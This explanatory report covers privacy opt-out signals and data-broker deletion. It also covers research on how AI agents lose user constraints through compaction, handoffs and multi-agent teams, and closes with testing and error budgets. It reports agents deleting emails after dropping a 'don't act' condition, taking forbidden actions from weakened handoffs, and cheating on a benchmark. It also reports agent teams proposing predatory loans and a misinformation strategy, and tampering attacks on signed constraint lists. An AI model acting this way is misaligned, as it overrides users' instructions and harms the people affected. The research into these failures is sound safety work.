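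Regulators also have to decide whether a signal expresses a choice if the browser sends it by default. Most of the state laws require an affirmative choice. The Brave browser turns GPC on automatically, and its developer argues that anyone who installs a privacy browser has already chosen. Advertising associations replied that people pick a browser for many reasons. Colorado accepts signals from browsers marketed for this purpose, as long as the browsers do not come pre-installed on a device, and California takes a similar view. Elsewhere the question is mostly open.

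From 1 January 2027, California will require every browser to include a setting that sends an opt-out signal. This should greatly increase the number of people who can send one, but they will still have to find the setting and turn it on. The state's rules for recipients may also change, as the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) for November lists possible amendments on opt-out signals.

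### One request to every data broker

GPC reaches only the sites a person visits and does not delete anything, so it does little about *data brokers*, businesses that collect and sell information about people they don't deal with directly. Californians already had the right to make brokers delete their data, but they had to know which brokers to ask. About 150 of the roughly 570 registered brokers reported receiving no deletion requests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026).

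In January 2026 the California Privacy Protection Agency, also known as CalPrivacy, opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which sends one request to all registered brokers. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains the process:

1. A resident enters details such as a name, email address and phone number. DROP turns each into a *hash*, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input.
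2. Brokers download the hashes. They put their own records into a standard format, hash them in the same way and look for matches.
3. When a broker finds a match, it must delete the person's information within 45 days unless the law lets it keep the data. If it collects the information again, it must delete it again.
4. The broker reports the result to DROP, where the resident can see it.

Brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. By early October more than 550,000 people had signed up for DROP. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), 99% of them had had information deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100 brokers. Smalley (2026) reports in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* that by late November DROP had more than 600,000 users, with an average of over 200 deletions each.

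These numbers are impressive for a system in its first months, but they come from the brokers' own reports. A broker reports "record not found" both when it has nothing on the person and when its record failed to match, perhaps because it holds an old email address, so the resident cannot tell which happened. NHS Digital had the same difficulty when a patient's objection was missing from its register. Adding details to the request improves the chance of a match but requires giving the state more information to hash. If several people match the same details, the broker may keep the data but must stop selling it.

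DROP also depends on brokers to register and describe themselves honestly. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) reports that some brokers have filed incorrect details, which carries a fine of $200 a day. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that another broker agreed to pay $36,400 over claims that it had registered late. Even a perfect register would leave out companies that collect data directly from their customers, and the law exempts some public records.

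### Robots.txt and AI training

Website owners have preferences about which crawlers copy their pages, and since 1994 they have been able to state them in a file called robots.txt. The file lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each should avoid. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, formalised the convention in 2022. Compliance is voluntary, so a crawler can read the file and fetch the pages anyway.

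Robots.txt controls who fetches a page, but many owners now care more about how the text is used afterwards. An owner may want a page to appear in search results but not in a model's training data. If one crawler gathers text for both purposes, the owner can allow one and refuse the other only if the crawler's operator provides a separate name for each use. Google did this in 2023 with "Google-Extended", a name that owners can block to keep their pages out of training for its Gemini models. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group to develop a common vocabulary for such preferences and ways to attach them to content. A common vocabulary would define what the preferences mean, but it would not by itself give anyone a reason to follow them.

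Site owners can detect some crawlers that ignore their rules themselves, because their logs show which pages a crawler fetched. In 2025 Emily Wenger and colleagues at Duke University used their institution's logs to follow 130 self-declared bots for 40 days while they varied the rules in robots.txt. The bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. Site owners cannot use logs to identify a crawler that gives a false name, or to learn what a company does with the text or whether it got a copy from another site that had no such rule.

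### When an AI agent carries the signal

A browser can attach GPC to every request because all of the person's web traffic passes through it. An *AI agent*, a model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools, may pass the person's data to other agents. In an example from Kochar and colleagues, a user asks an agent to book a trip. The agent reads the user's calendar and hands the booking to a travel agent (also an AI), which sends the user's name and dates to a hotel's agent and a booking system. The user knows only about the first agent. Each agent has to forward the user's preference along with the data, or the next one will act without that preference.

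The main protocols for this traffic are the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol, which connects agents to each other. Neither has a privacy preference field yet, so Kochar and colleagues put GPC in a general-purpose field for extra information and built eight prototypes around it. In one, an agent plans a trip to Japan. Without a preference, the system saves the trip to the user's profile and logs the conversation. When every message includes the preference, the server blocks both, and the user still gets the same itinerary.

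Another prototype shows how the signal can have little effect on a company in the middle. An agent asks eight technology publishers about a phone, and its requests go through the AI provider's software. The publishers that honour the preference stop logging the requests, but the provider's log of whom the agent contacted and what it asked stays almost the same.

The prototypes show that agents can carry a signal, but they provide little evidence of whether companies would comply, because the same team wrote both the senders and the recipients. Existing products offer limited choices. Kochar and colleagues examined the documentation of 30 AI products from 18 companies in October 2026. Of the 29 products to which an opt-out from the sale or sharing of data for advertising applied, only 14 offered one. Only six of the 30 let users refuse human review of their data. The documentation did not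 state the default for 60% of the settings they found.

GPC also cannot express some preferences about agents, such as whether an agent may keep running after it finishes a task or buy a non-refundable ticket without asking. Kochar and colleagues propose separate preferences for whether an agent may be present, what it may collect, how it may use the data, whether it may stay and what it may decide alone. They also propose that agents collect and share only what the task requires unless the user agrees to more. With that default, a lost signal would do less harm, because the next agent would still be limited to what the task requires. The default is hard to enforce, however, because someone has to decide what data a request in ordinary language requires. Users can check what an agent has kept if it runs on their own machine, but they have to trust the company if it runs on the company's servers.

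### Is one bit enough?

GPC is a crude way to express a preference. A user might be happy for a local newspaper to share their data with advertisers but object when a health site does the same. GPC lets users make exceptions for particular sites, but not for particular kinds of data or buyers. It also does not stop a site from using its own records of a user to choose advertisements.

A richer signal would represent such preferences better, but it would take more work for everyone involved. P3P had a much larger vocabulary, and few websites adopted it. Kochar and colleagues acknowledge that their longer list of controls could exhaust users as cookie banners do, and they have not yet tested the list with users. For the sale of data, one bit is reasonable because the legal right is itself yes-or-no. When the signal conflicts with a user's earlier choice, most state laws let the site point this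 out and ask the user to confirm the exception. However, sites could ask so often that the signal saves nobody any effort.

The objection about cost is stronger for small sites. California's law applies to a business that meets any one of several tests, such as having annual revenue of about $25 million or dealing in the data of 100,000 consumers. A site that shares its visitors' data with advertisers could reach the second figure with fewer than 300 new Californian visitors a day. Its owner may have no engineer and may not know what the advertising code does. Even companies with lawyers find GPC harder to implement than it looks, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Navigating Global Privacy Control’s Not-So-Simple Implementation*, which cites misconfigurations and faults in the systems that pass the signal on.

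Exempting more small sites would reduce these costs, but visitors cannot tell which sites are exempt. It would be better to concentrate enforcement where one correction fixes many sites. Hausladen and colleagues recommend starting with big publishers, which tend to configure all their sites the same way. Suppliers of consent software are another good target, since small sites usually keep the default settings. If those defaults honour every signal, a site's owner doesn't have to work out where each visitor lives. The site will, however, lose some advertising income from visitors the law does not protect.

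## Keeping preferences intact when AI agents share work

A preference can also disappear inside one company's software, among AI agents that are all trying to cooperate. An agent works from its *context*, the text that its model can read at one time, including the user's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of the agent's tools. An instruction such as "don't email the client before Friday" usually exists only as a sentence in that text. If the agent shortens the text to save room, or summarizes the job for another agent, the new version may omit the sentence, and then nothing else will stop an agent from emailing the client early.

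### What a summary leaves out

A long job can exceed the maximum length of a model's context. Most agent software then has the model summarise its work so far, deletes the original text and continues from the summary, a process called *compaction*. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent waited at first. After compaction, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails and left out the condition. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails. On one set of software tasks, summaries kept at most 28.6% of such side conditions under any setting tested.

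Earlier tests of compaction mostly used smaller models and artificial histories. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) looked at 44 real sessions in which people had worked with a coding agent for long enough to trigger compaction. One language model listed the 269 constraints users had stated, and another judged whether the next summary still contained each one. The summaries dropped 19% of the constraints overall. They dropped 6.2% of statements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions on how to work and 36.8% of instructions on what to leave alone.

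Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue the task, and may omit the rules because it can continue without them. The agent can also recover some missing information from its files. If the summary omits the user's request for a search box, the agent may find a partly built one in the code, but it can't learn from the code that the user wanted the login page left alone.

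These percentages depend on the AI judge used, and the overall loss was 24.5% when judged by a model from a different family. Salle and colleagues only compared the instructions with the summaries, so they do not know how often an agent later broke an instruction it had lost.

Repeated compaction makes the loss worse, because each summary builds on the one before. Salle and colleagues measured this on a benchmark where agents rebuild an existing program under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the software's instructions for each summary explicitly called for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. The two GPT models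 averaged between 15 and 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold, so they may have written more of the later summaries, which would account for part of the rise.

The benchmark's scores showed little of this. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether compaction came early or late, since their progress was saved in files. Losing the rules did not start the cheating either, because the agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues think an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it. The email test is better evidence that losing a condition changes what an agent does.

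### Rules that fade without disappearing

A model can stop following a rule that is still in its context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models a scripted debugging job and told them early on to read a file containing eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. At a chosen turn between the 5th and 25th, the user asked for a long report, which a program checked against every rule.

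Over 4,416 trials, the clearest decline was in Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points, which fell from 73% of trials at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. The model still always included the incident number. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the same ban fell from 60% to 10%. An operator who checked only for the incident number would have thought that both models were still following their instructions.

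Gamage concludes that prohibitions weaken over a conversation while requirements last, but the results only partly support this. Gamage recorded compliance with each rule for just four of the models. Gemma 4 31B broke the ban on bullet points only twice in 363 trials, and Nemotron 120B's compliance rose and fell without a clear trend. Most of the other prohibitions held. Even at turn 25, Mistral and Qwen avoided headings, the first person and the word "however" in at least 87% of trials, although Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks fell from 100% to 53%. Throughout the conversation, Qwen met the requirement to end its report with an audit tag in no more than 47% of trials. Bullet points and code blocks are common in technical reports, so the models' writing habits may matter more than whether a rule is a prohibition.

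Gamage thinks the models pay less attention to the rules as more text accumulates. Another possible cause is that a model copies its own earlier responses. Each response with an incident number gives it an example to follow, while a response without bullet points contains nothing to copy. The experiment could not separate these two causes. It also did not test whether compliance with a rule such as "never reveal a password" declines at the same rate as compliance with a formatting rule.

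The proposed remedy is to repeat the rules at least every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral. Those intervals are based on when compliance falls to 50%, so an operator who cares about a rule should repeat it much sooner. When Gamage added 20 tool descriptions to the context, as many real agents have, Qwen obeyed the ban on bullet points in only 10% of trials at turn 5.

### A condition that becomes a caveat

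When one agent passes work to another, it can mention a condition without conveying that the condition is binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a company wants to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline. A reviewing agent finds that the summary describes non-public security controls and that the security team has not approved sharing it. The handoff mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality to complete afterwards. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway. A check for whether the handoff mentioned the missing approval would not catch this problem.

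Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 such episodes with six model configurations. In every one, a reviewer with the full record correctly identified the condition. A model then wrote the handoff, and an *executor*, the agent that takes the final action, chose what to do without seeing the full policy. Each comparison used the same tasks for every type of handoff.

| Type of handoff | Condition no longer binding | Executor chose a forbidden action |
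|---|---|---|
| States the condition directly | 0% | 0% |
| Shortens the record but keeps its structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Cites a similar case as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Puts an existing plan before the condition | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeats that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Leaves the approval for the next agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarises the record several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |

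Repeated summaries damaged the most handoffs, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. A test that checks only final actions would miss the damage in the second row, where every executor happened to choose a permitted action.

The rates don't measure how often ordinary agents weaken a condition, because the team designed each type of handoff to make the condition hard to preserve. The several summaries in the last row were also simulated within a single response. The executor was told to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it, so an executor that sent the vendor summary was following its instructions. A more suspicious executor might have asked about the approval, but it would also have asked about many conditions that people had already settled.

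### When no agent checks the whole

Dividing a job among agents can leave each with a reasonable task and none responsible for the result. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams that used the same model, on 12 tasks where business goals conflict with ethics. Ten of the tasks were to write a consulting proposal, each based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company, and the other two were to write software. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher than single agents on the business goals and lower on ethics, which for the proposals meant following the principles in Anthropic's constitution.

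In one task, a bank asks how to make more money from consumer loans. In a shorter account of the work, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because this would be predatory lending, and suggested financial health programmes instead. The team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and giving them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing offers, to "extend customer relationships".

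The transcripts show how the ethical concern got lost. Agents with broad roles raised it, but agents told to search the web or project revenue worked only on their own parts, ignored emails from the agents who objected, and later stopped writing to them. In a task to build a news recommender, one agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without mentioning the difference.

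An AI model graded the proposals and could have been rewarding cautious language, so Shen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the single agents an average of 0.72 and the teams 0.38. The AI grader gave them 0.85 and 0.42, a larger gap in the same direction. Single agents also refused more tasks, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about 22% of the difference.

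The gap depended on the model. With Opus 4.5, it almost vanished on the consulting tasks and one of the software tasks but remained on the news recommender. GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gap, though its single agents also scored low on ethics.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) repeated the software tasks with five Claude models. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was required to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

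No program could both treat enough of the sepsis patients and keep to the budget, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and nobody else would exceed the budget, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people, so it would miss at least half the cases.

Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part of the program. The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases caught. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, scored about 59 percentage points lower as a team than as a single agent. Opus 4.7 fell by 36 points and Opus 4.6 by 35, but Opus 4.1 fell by only about 5 and Sonnet 4.6 by about 1. On the news recommender, Mythos Preview fell least, by 3 points, while the other four fell by 12 to 17. A model's result on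 one task therefore poorly predicted how a team of its agents would do on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues judge the teams against the single agent's choice. Few people would object to that standard when a missed case is fatal. But the instructions also set a budget, so a team that met it was following an instruction too. The score therefore reflects which goal a team prioritized as well as how carefully its agents worked.

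To explain the gap, the researchers looked for *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. They had a Claude model read the transcripts for signs that an agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, or tried to fix the problem. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Among runs alike in all three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The Claude model had each run's outcome before it read the transcripts, which could have biased its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news recommender, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

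### Giving one agent the duty and the authority

Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap on either task, even when they were told to test the whole system for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that they were responsible for safety didn't work either, nor did having them report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped the Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview teams somewhat.

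The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one of the programmers the *safety lead*. The lead had to make sure that the finished program met the safety goal, and was allowed to change any file to do so, whoever had written it. With both changes, teams did as well as single agents on the sepsis task for all five models. On the news recommender, teams came within a few points of single agents, except with Opus 4.6, where they remained 8 points behind.

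On the sepsis task, a safety lead without the document worked well for three of the models but unevenly for the other two. The document alone helped modestly, probably by making each programmer more cautious about their own part, since agents did not test the program more often or find more problems. In the consulting tasks, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command was enough to raise Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent. The lead's power to change other agents' work resembles the authority a human needs when responsible for an outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

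### Agents that work for different users

The agents in these teams all worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each work for a different person but all depend on something shared. In one of its four settings, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people have their assistants place a group order or make a joint booking. One person makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish or paying more than an equal share so that others pay less, and the researchers check whether the final order or booking respects it.

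A single *coordinator*, one agent that receives everyone's requests, honoured the specific request about twice as often as the teams did. In team episodes that ended with an order or booking, the agent that placed the order or booking had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The request was in that agent's context at the time in only 47% to 67% of cases. In the other cases where the request had been sent, the agent had not yet read the message, much as a distant server may act on an old copy of a permission.

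Agents followed the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in context, compared with 19% to 36% when it was not, so even agents that had read it often didn't follow it. In most episodes, an agent also made at least one edit that went against the request, such as removing the requested item or adding one the person had declined.

Paliskara and colleagues reran episodes in which Claude teams had failed, using different remedies. They also reran the episodes unchanged, because a second attempt can succeed by chance.

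| Change before the rerun | Claude Opus 5 kept the request | Claude Sonnet 5 kept the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The platform blocks checkout while the agent has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same block, plus notes on each item and confirmation from its owner | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Adding a lead made almost no difference, because a lead with unread messages can place the wrong order as easily as any other agent. Without the first row, 47.4% might have looked like a success. The block dealt with the unread messages directly instead of relying on the agent to remember to check them.

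In another setting, a lead helped a great deal by setting priorities, which the teams had lacked. Researchers' agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs, and the score was the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible. Opus 5 teams reached 30% and their coordinators 64%, while Sonnet 5 teams reached 12% and their coordinators 32%. As teams grew, many agents did nothing. Among Sonnet 5 agents, 66% acted in teams of four but only 10% in teams of sixteen. Teams of four and eight scored higher than the coordinator when they were given a lead that had no jobs of its own and was told to finish the most valuable work.

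In a clinic setting, agents also failed because they did not act on information they already had. Each agent tried to get an urgent patient an appointment at a fully booked clinic. When the relevant facts arrived over several calls and a patient missed the deadline, the Opus 5 agent handling that patient already had every fact in 57% of cases, so more communication would not have helped much in those cases. Opus 5 teams did better when their agents could not message each other and relied on the clinic's shared notes and calendar. Explicit instructions to book a same-day visit, use information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call raised success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

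All these outcomes come from logs of what the agents did, so they are more reliable than results based on an AI judge's opinion. The team did use Claude judges to decide whether agents had invented claims or interfered with others' jobs without consent, but didn't check those judgments against people's. The researchers wrote the scenarios to create conflict but leave room for compromise, so the results don't show how often group orders go wrong in ordinary use.

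### Keeping conditions in a separate list

When a summary or handoff might drop a condition, the software can store the condition separately and add it unchanged to every agent's context. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a separate channel for constraints restored those that compaction had removed, and another in which reminding each agent of the user's original request reduced unauthorised actions.

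The wording on the list matters. Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, most of which no longer made a condition binding, and restored the original in four parts: an instruction to stop, what must happen first, who can permit the action, and what to do in the meantime. They tested each version on two kinds of executor. Executors chose the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs with the unrepaired handoffs, in 7.0% when everything except the instruction to stop was restored, and never when all four parts were restored. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only the instruction to stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing prerequisite reduced them to 73.4%. "Security has not approved this" is therefore a weaker entry than "do not send this until security approves it", at least for an executor told to stop only for explicit conditions.

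Sun and colleagues also left the 64 handoffs as they were and told the executor to check authorisation before acting. A mild version of this instruction reduced the rate of forbidden actions to 1.6%, and stricter versions, or a record of the actual permissions, reduced it to zero. But 95.3% of the handoffs still did not present the condition as binding, so another agent that later used the same handoff without a check could still take the forbidden action.

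### What a signature can guarantee

A separate list introduces a new risk, because someone could alter it. Software can detect this with a *digital signature*, a code calculated from the text and a secret key. If anyone changes the text without the key, the signature no longer matches. Chen and colleagues tested signed lists on 48 invented tasks, such as setting access rights or payment limits. Their method has four steps:

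1. One agent reads the user's request and lists each requirement as an exact quotation plus a formula that a program can check.
2. Software removes any item whose quotation does not appear in the request, then signs the list.
3. Other agents propose settings for their parts of the task, and a final agent combines them into a decision.
4. The software checks the signature when the list arrives, and later checks the decision against every formula. If the decision breaks a requirement, the final agent gets one chance to correct it, after which the system does nothing.

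When an attacker altered an unsigned list in transit, 79.2% of runs with the small model Qwen3-8B ended in a decision that broke one of the user's requirements. Signing the list reduced this to zero, but the system also completed none of these tasks because it refused to act on an altered list.

The signature proves only that the list has not changed since the software signed it. Suppose a user writes "spend no more than £500 unless the director approves", and the first agent overlooks the sentence or writes a formula for £5,000. The software will still sign the list, every later agent will find the signature valid, and a decision to spend £4,000 will pass the check. The quotation requirement stops the agent from inventing a rule, but not from missing one or translating it wrongly. Similarly, a signed copy of NHS Digital's register would have proved that nobody had tampered with it, even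 though 150,000 objections were missing.

Such mistakes were common. Qwen3-8B captured 85.1% of the requirements correctly. Even without an attacker, 14.6% of runs with a signed list broke a requirement, but none did when the researchers supplied a perfect list. Attackers could also exploit this step. When Chen and colleagues added one misleading line before the list was signed, the share of unsafe decisions rose to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. In all of these cases, the list was already wrong when the software signed it.

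Extra checks before signing blocked all the unsafe decisions from this attack, but they also refused 45.8% of ordinary requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. The checks looked for words taken from the researchers' own attacks, so a new attack might get past them. Showing the user the list before work begins could catch some mistakes more easily, though people who see many such lists may stop reading them.

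A program was better than an AI model at checking decisions against the list. On the same Qwen3-8B runs, the program caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, compared with 59.0% for the AI checker, and it raised far fewer false alarms. But a program can check only requirements that can be written as a formula, such as a spending limit, and not a request to be tactful with a grieving customer.

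### Matching the remedy to the loss

These remedies deal with different causes, which is why a lead could help one group of agents and do nothing for another.

| Remedy | Loss it can prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate list of binding conditions | A summary or handoff drops or softens a condition | The list may be wrong from the start, or an agent may ignore it |
| Check before an irreversible action | An agent acts on a damaged handoff or before reading its messages | Later agents may use the same damaged handoff without a check |
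| Named safety lead | Nobody tests the combined result or sets priorities | The lead may lack information or the power to change others' work |
| One coordinator | Agents for different users act on separate information | The coordinator has to see everyone's requests and may still choose badly |

The check is the best place to start when an action is hard to undo, such as deleting emails, sending a confidential document or paying for an order. It protects against mistakes whether they come from compaction, a handoff or an unread message. It works best if it uses a source outside the agents' own messages. For the vendor summary, the program that sends the document could look up the approval in the security team's records instead of relying on the handoff. Most of Sun and colleagues' checks were instructions that a model could ignore, while the block on checkout in *Worse Together* was part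 of the software.

Preferences about how to do the work have to be enforced from the start, because a check at the end comes too late. If a user asks an agent not to read a private folder, that instruction has to be in the agent's context from the beginning, or the software has to deny access to the folder. A simple check also cannot determine whether a loan proposal exploits poor customers. An agent or a person has to review the whole proposal and be able to send it back.

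A coordinator avoids many handoffs, but its users must trust one agent to hold their private information and decide between them. Someone also has to tell it how to weigh their requests, which raises the problem of combining preferences again. People who use assistants from different companies may have no shared coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues point out that agents may also lack a team lead when they meet in a shared workspace that nobody designed for them.

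Operators should test any of these arrangements with their own agents, since the results varied so much between models and tasks. Outside researchers will find this expensive, because running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens. An operator can start with a much smaller test by giving its agents a harmless condition, such as "do not send this until Alex approves", forcing several compactions and handoffs, and checking whether the agents send the message without approval.

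## Checking that preferences are honoured and repairing failures

A planted instruction can also test a system that has no AI agents in it. A health service could register an opt-out for an invented patient with each supplier of practice software, then look for that patient in the next file it prepares for researchers. This is an *end-to-end test*, a check that enters a known preference at the start and looks at the final outcome. It can reveal a loss anywhere along the route, so nobody has to guess the cause beforehand. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a failure and what to do about it. A working procedure has eight steps:

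1. Define a violation by what happens to people.
2. Plant test preferences on every route a real preference can take.
3. Set targets for how often the system must be right and how fast staff must fix mistakes.
4. Release each change to a small part of the system first.
5. Watch the outcome separately for each supplier and each version of the software.
6. Stop the faulty part when it meets a condition agreed in advance.
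7. Repair the fault and, as far as possible, its effects.
8. Tell the people affected.

### Defining a violation

For the NHS opt-out, a violation might be defined as "a file leaves NHS Digital with the record of a patient whose practice recorded an objection more than 24 hours earlier". The 24 hours allow time for objections to be copied between computers. Using the practice's record matters more, because a count based on NHS Digital's own register would miss the objections that SystmOne lost.

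Engineers have the same difficulty with much simpler services. Web servers attach a status code to each reply, and 200 means success. Scott (2021), in *Avoiding the 'SLOs as Reliability Theater' trap*, points out that a team that measures users' happiness by the share of 200s will get no warning if the server returns wrong data with that code. Google's *Service Level Objectives* recommends starting from what users care about, and sometimes measuring on the user's device, because a page can be slow there even when the server replied quickly.

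The definition also has to specify how to count disclosures. The total is a hundred whether one patient's record appears in a hundred files or a hundred patients' records appear in one file. Murphy (2022) makes a similar complaint in *What SRE Could Be*, that reliability targets do not distinguish one outage of 100 minutes from 100 outages of one minute. An operator can avoid the problem by reporting both the number of people affected and the number of disclosures.

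### Planting test preferences

In July 2026 the pseudonymous outside researcher cereblab tested Grok Build, xAI's coding assistant. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) describes the test. The researcher put a file containing a unique phrase into a software project, told the assistant to reply "OK" without reading any files, and recorded everything it sent over the internet. The assistant uploaded the entire project, including its history, and cereblab found the phrase after rebuilding the project from the recorded upload. The test gave the same result on a second project.

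The test's result depended on where cereblab looked. In a similar run, the phrase did not appear in the messages that the assistant sent to the AI model, so a test of those messages alone would have passed. The upload went through a separate channel to a storage service. With a project of about 12 gigabytes that the model never read, the messages came to 192 kilobytes, while the storage channel had carried more than 5 gigabytes when cereblab stopped recording. An earlier draft had concluded the opposite, that the large uploads failed, because cereblab had measured traffic from only one of the programs involved. The test showed that the data reached xAI's storage, but not that xAI trained any model on it.

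A planted test needs a comparison, because an invented patient who is missing from the researchers' file may have been removed by the opt-out or may never have entered the system. The tester should add a second invented patient who has not opted out and should appear in the file. The test records should also vary, since a fault may affect only patients who have changed practice, or only objections that are several years old. Some of the records should come from people outside the supplier's control, because a supplier that can recognise test records can treat them better than real ones.

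### How many checks are enough

Suppose 50 suppliers each hold 2% of a system's preferences, and one loses every preference it holds. The system still honours 98% of preferences, so it meets a target of 97%. If an inspector checks *n* preferences at random, the chance that none of them comes from the faulty supplier is 0.98ⁿ.

| Preferences checked at random | Chance of missing the fault |
|---|---|
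| 20 | 67% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 149 | 5% |

One planted test per supplier also takes 50 checks, and it is certain to find this fault because the supplier loses every preference. If the supplier lost only one preference in ten, a single planted test would find the fault 10% of the time, and the operator would need 29 tests per supplier, or 1,450 in all, to have a 95% chance of finding it. A random sample of the same size would be almost as likely to find it.

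A sample with no violations doesn't prove that there are none. Let *p* be the true share of violations. The chance that *n* random checks all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. By this *rule of three*, the operator can be 95% confident after *n* clean checks that the violation rate is below about 3/n. For a hundred clean checks, that limit is about 3%. Supporting a claim that 99.9% of preferences are honoured takes about 3,000 clean checks, and even then a system with ten million preferences could be violating nearly 10,000 of them.

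The rule applies only if the checks are a random sample of the preferences that matter. No sample from NHS Digital's register, however large, could have included an objection that was missing from the register. Planted tests are not a random sample either, so 3,000 successful tests don't establish a 99.9% success rate for real patients. The two methods work best together, with planted tests to find broken routes and a random sample of people to estimate how many preferences the system loses.

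### Targets and error budgets

Engineers who run large online services expect some failures and set limits on them. Google developed this approach and called it *site reliability engineering*. A *service level indicator* is a measurement, such as the share of requests that succeed. A *service level objective* (SLO) is the target for that measurement over a stated period. A *service level agreement* is a contract with consequences, such as a refund, for missing the target.

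The difference between the objective and 100% is the *error budget*. In an example from Google's *Embracing Risk*, a service that receives 2.5 million requests a day and has a target of 99.99% can fail 250 of them and still meet the target. Product managers set the objective, and an automatic monitoring system measures the result. Developers may keep releasing new versions while some of the budget remains. If failures use it up, releases stop while engineers make the service more reliable. Developers want to release quickly and reliability engineers want fewer risky changes, but both have accepted the budget in advance.

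By the same arithmetic, a 99.9% target for ten million opt-outs allows 10,000 violations. Few people would accept 10,000 patients losing their privacy each quarter, and Google's reasons for tolerating errors mostly don't apply to such violations. One reason is that users can't notice a tiny improvement, because their phones and networks fail far more often than the service does. But an unreliable phone doesn't make the disclosure of a medical record less harmful. Google also compares the cost of an improvement with the revenue it brings. For a service that earns $1 million, going from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900. A disclosure that nobody discovers loses no revenue, so preventing it would be worth nothing by this calculation.

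Google warns against greatly exceeding a service's reliability target, since users come to rely on the better performance. For this reason, its engineers deliberately took an internal service called Chubby offline from time to time. Health services should not apply this practice to patients' objections, since that would mean deliberately failing to honour some of them.

Google treats leaks of private data differently from other failures. If a contacts application sometimes fails to show profile pictures, engineers fix it while it runs. If it shows one person's contacts to somebody else, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down. The number of errors could be the same in both cases, but a missing picture appears on the next attempt, while the disclosure of someone's contacts can't be undone.

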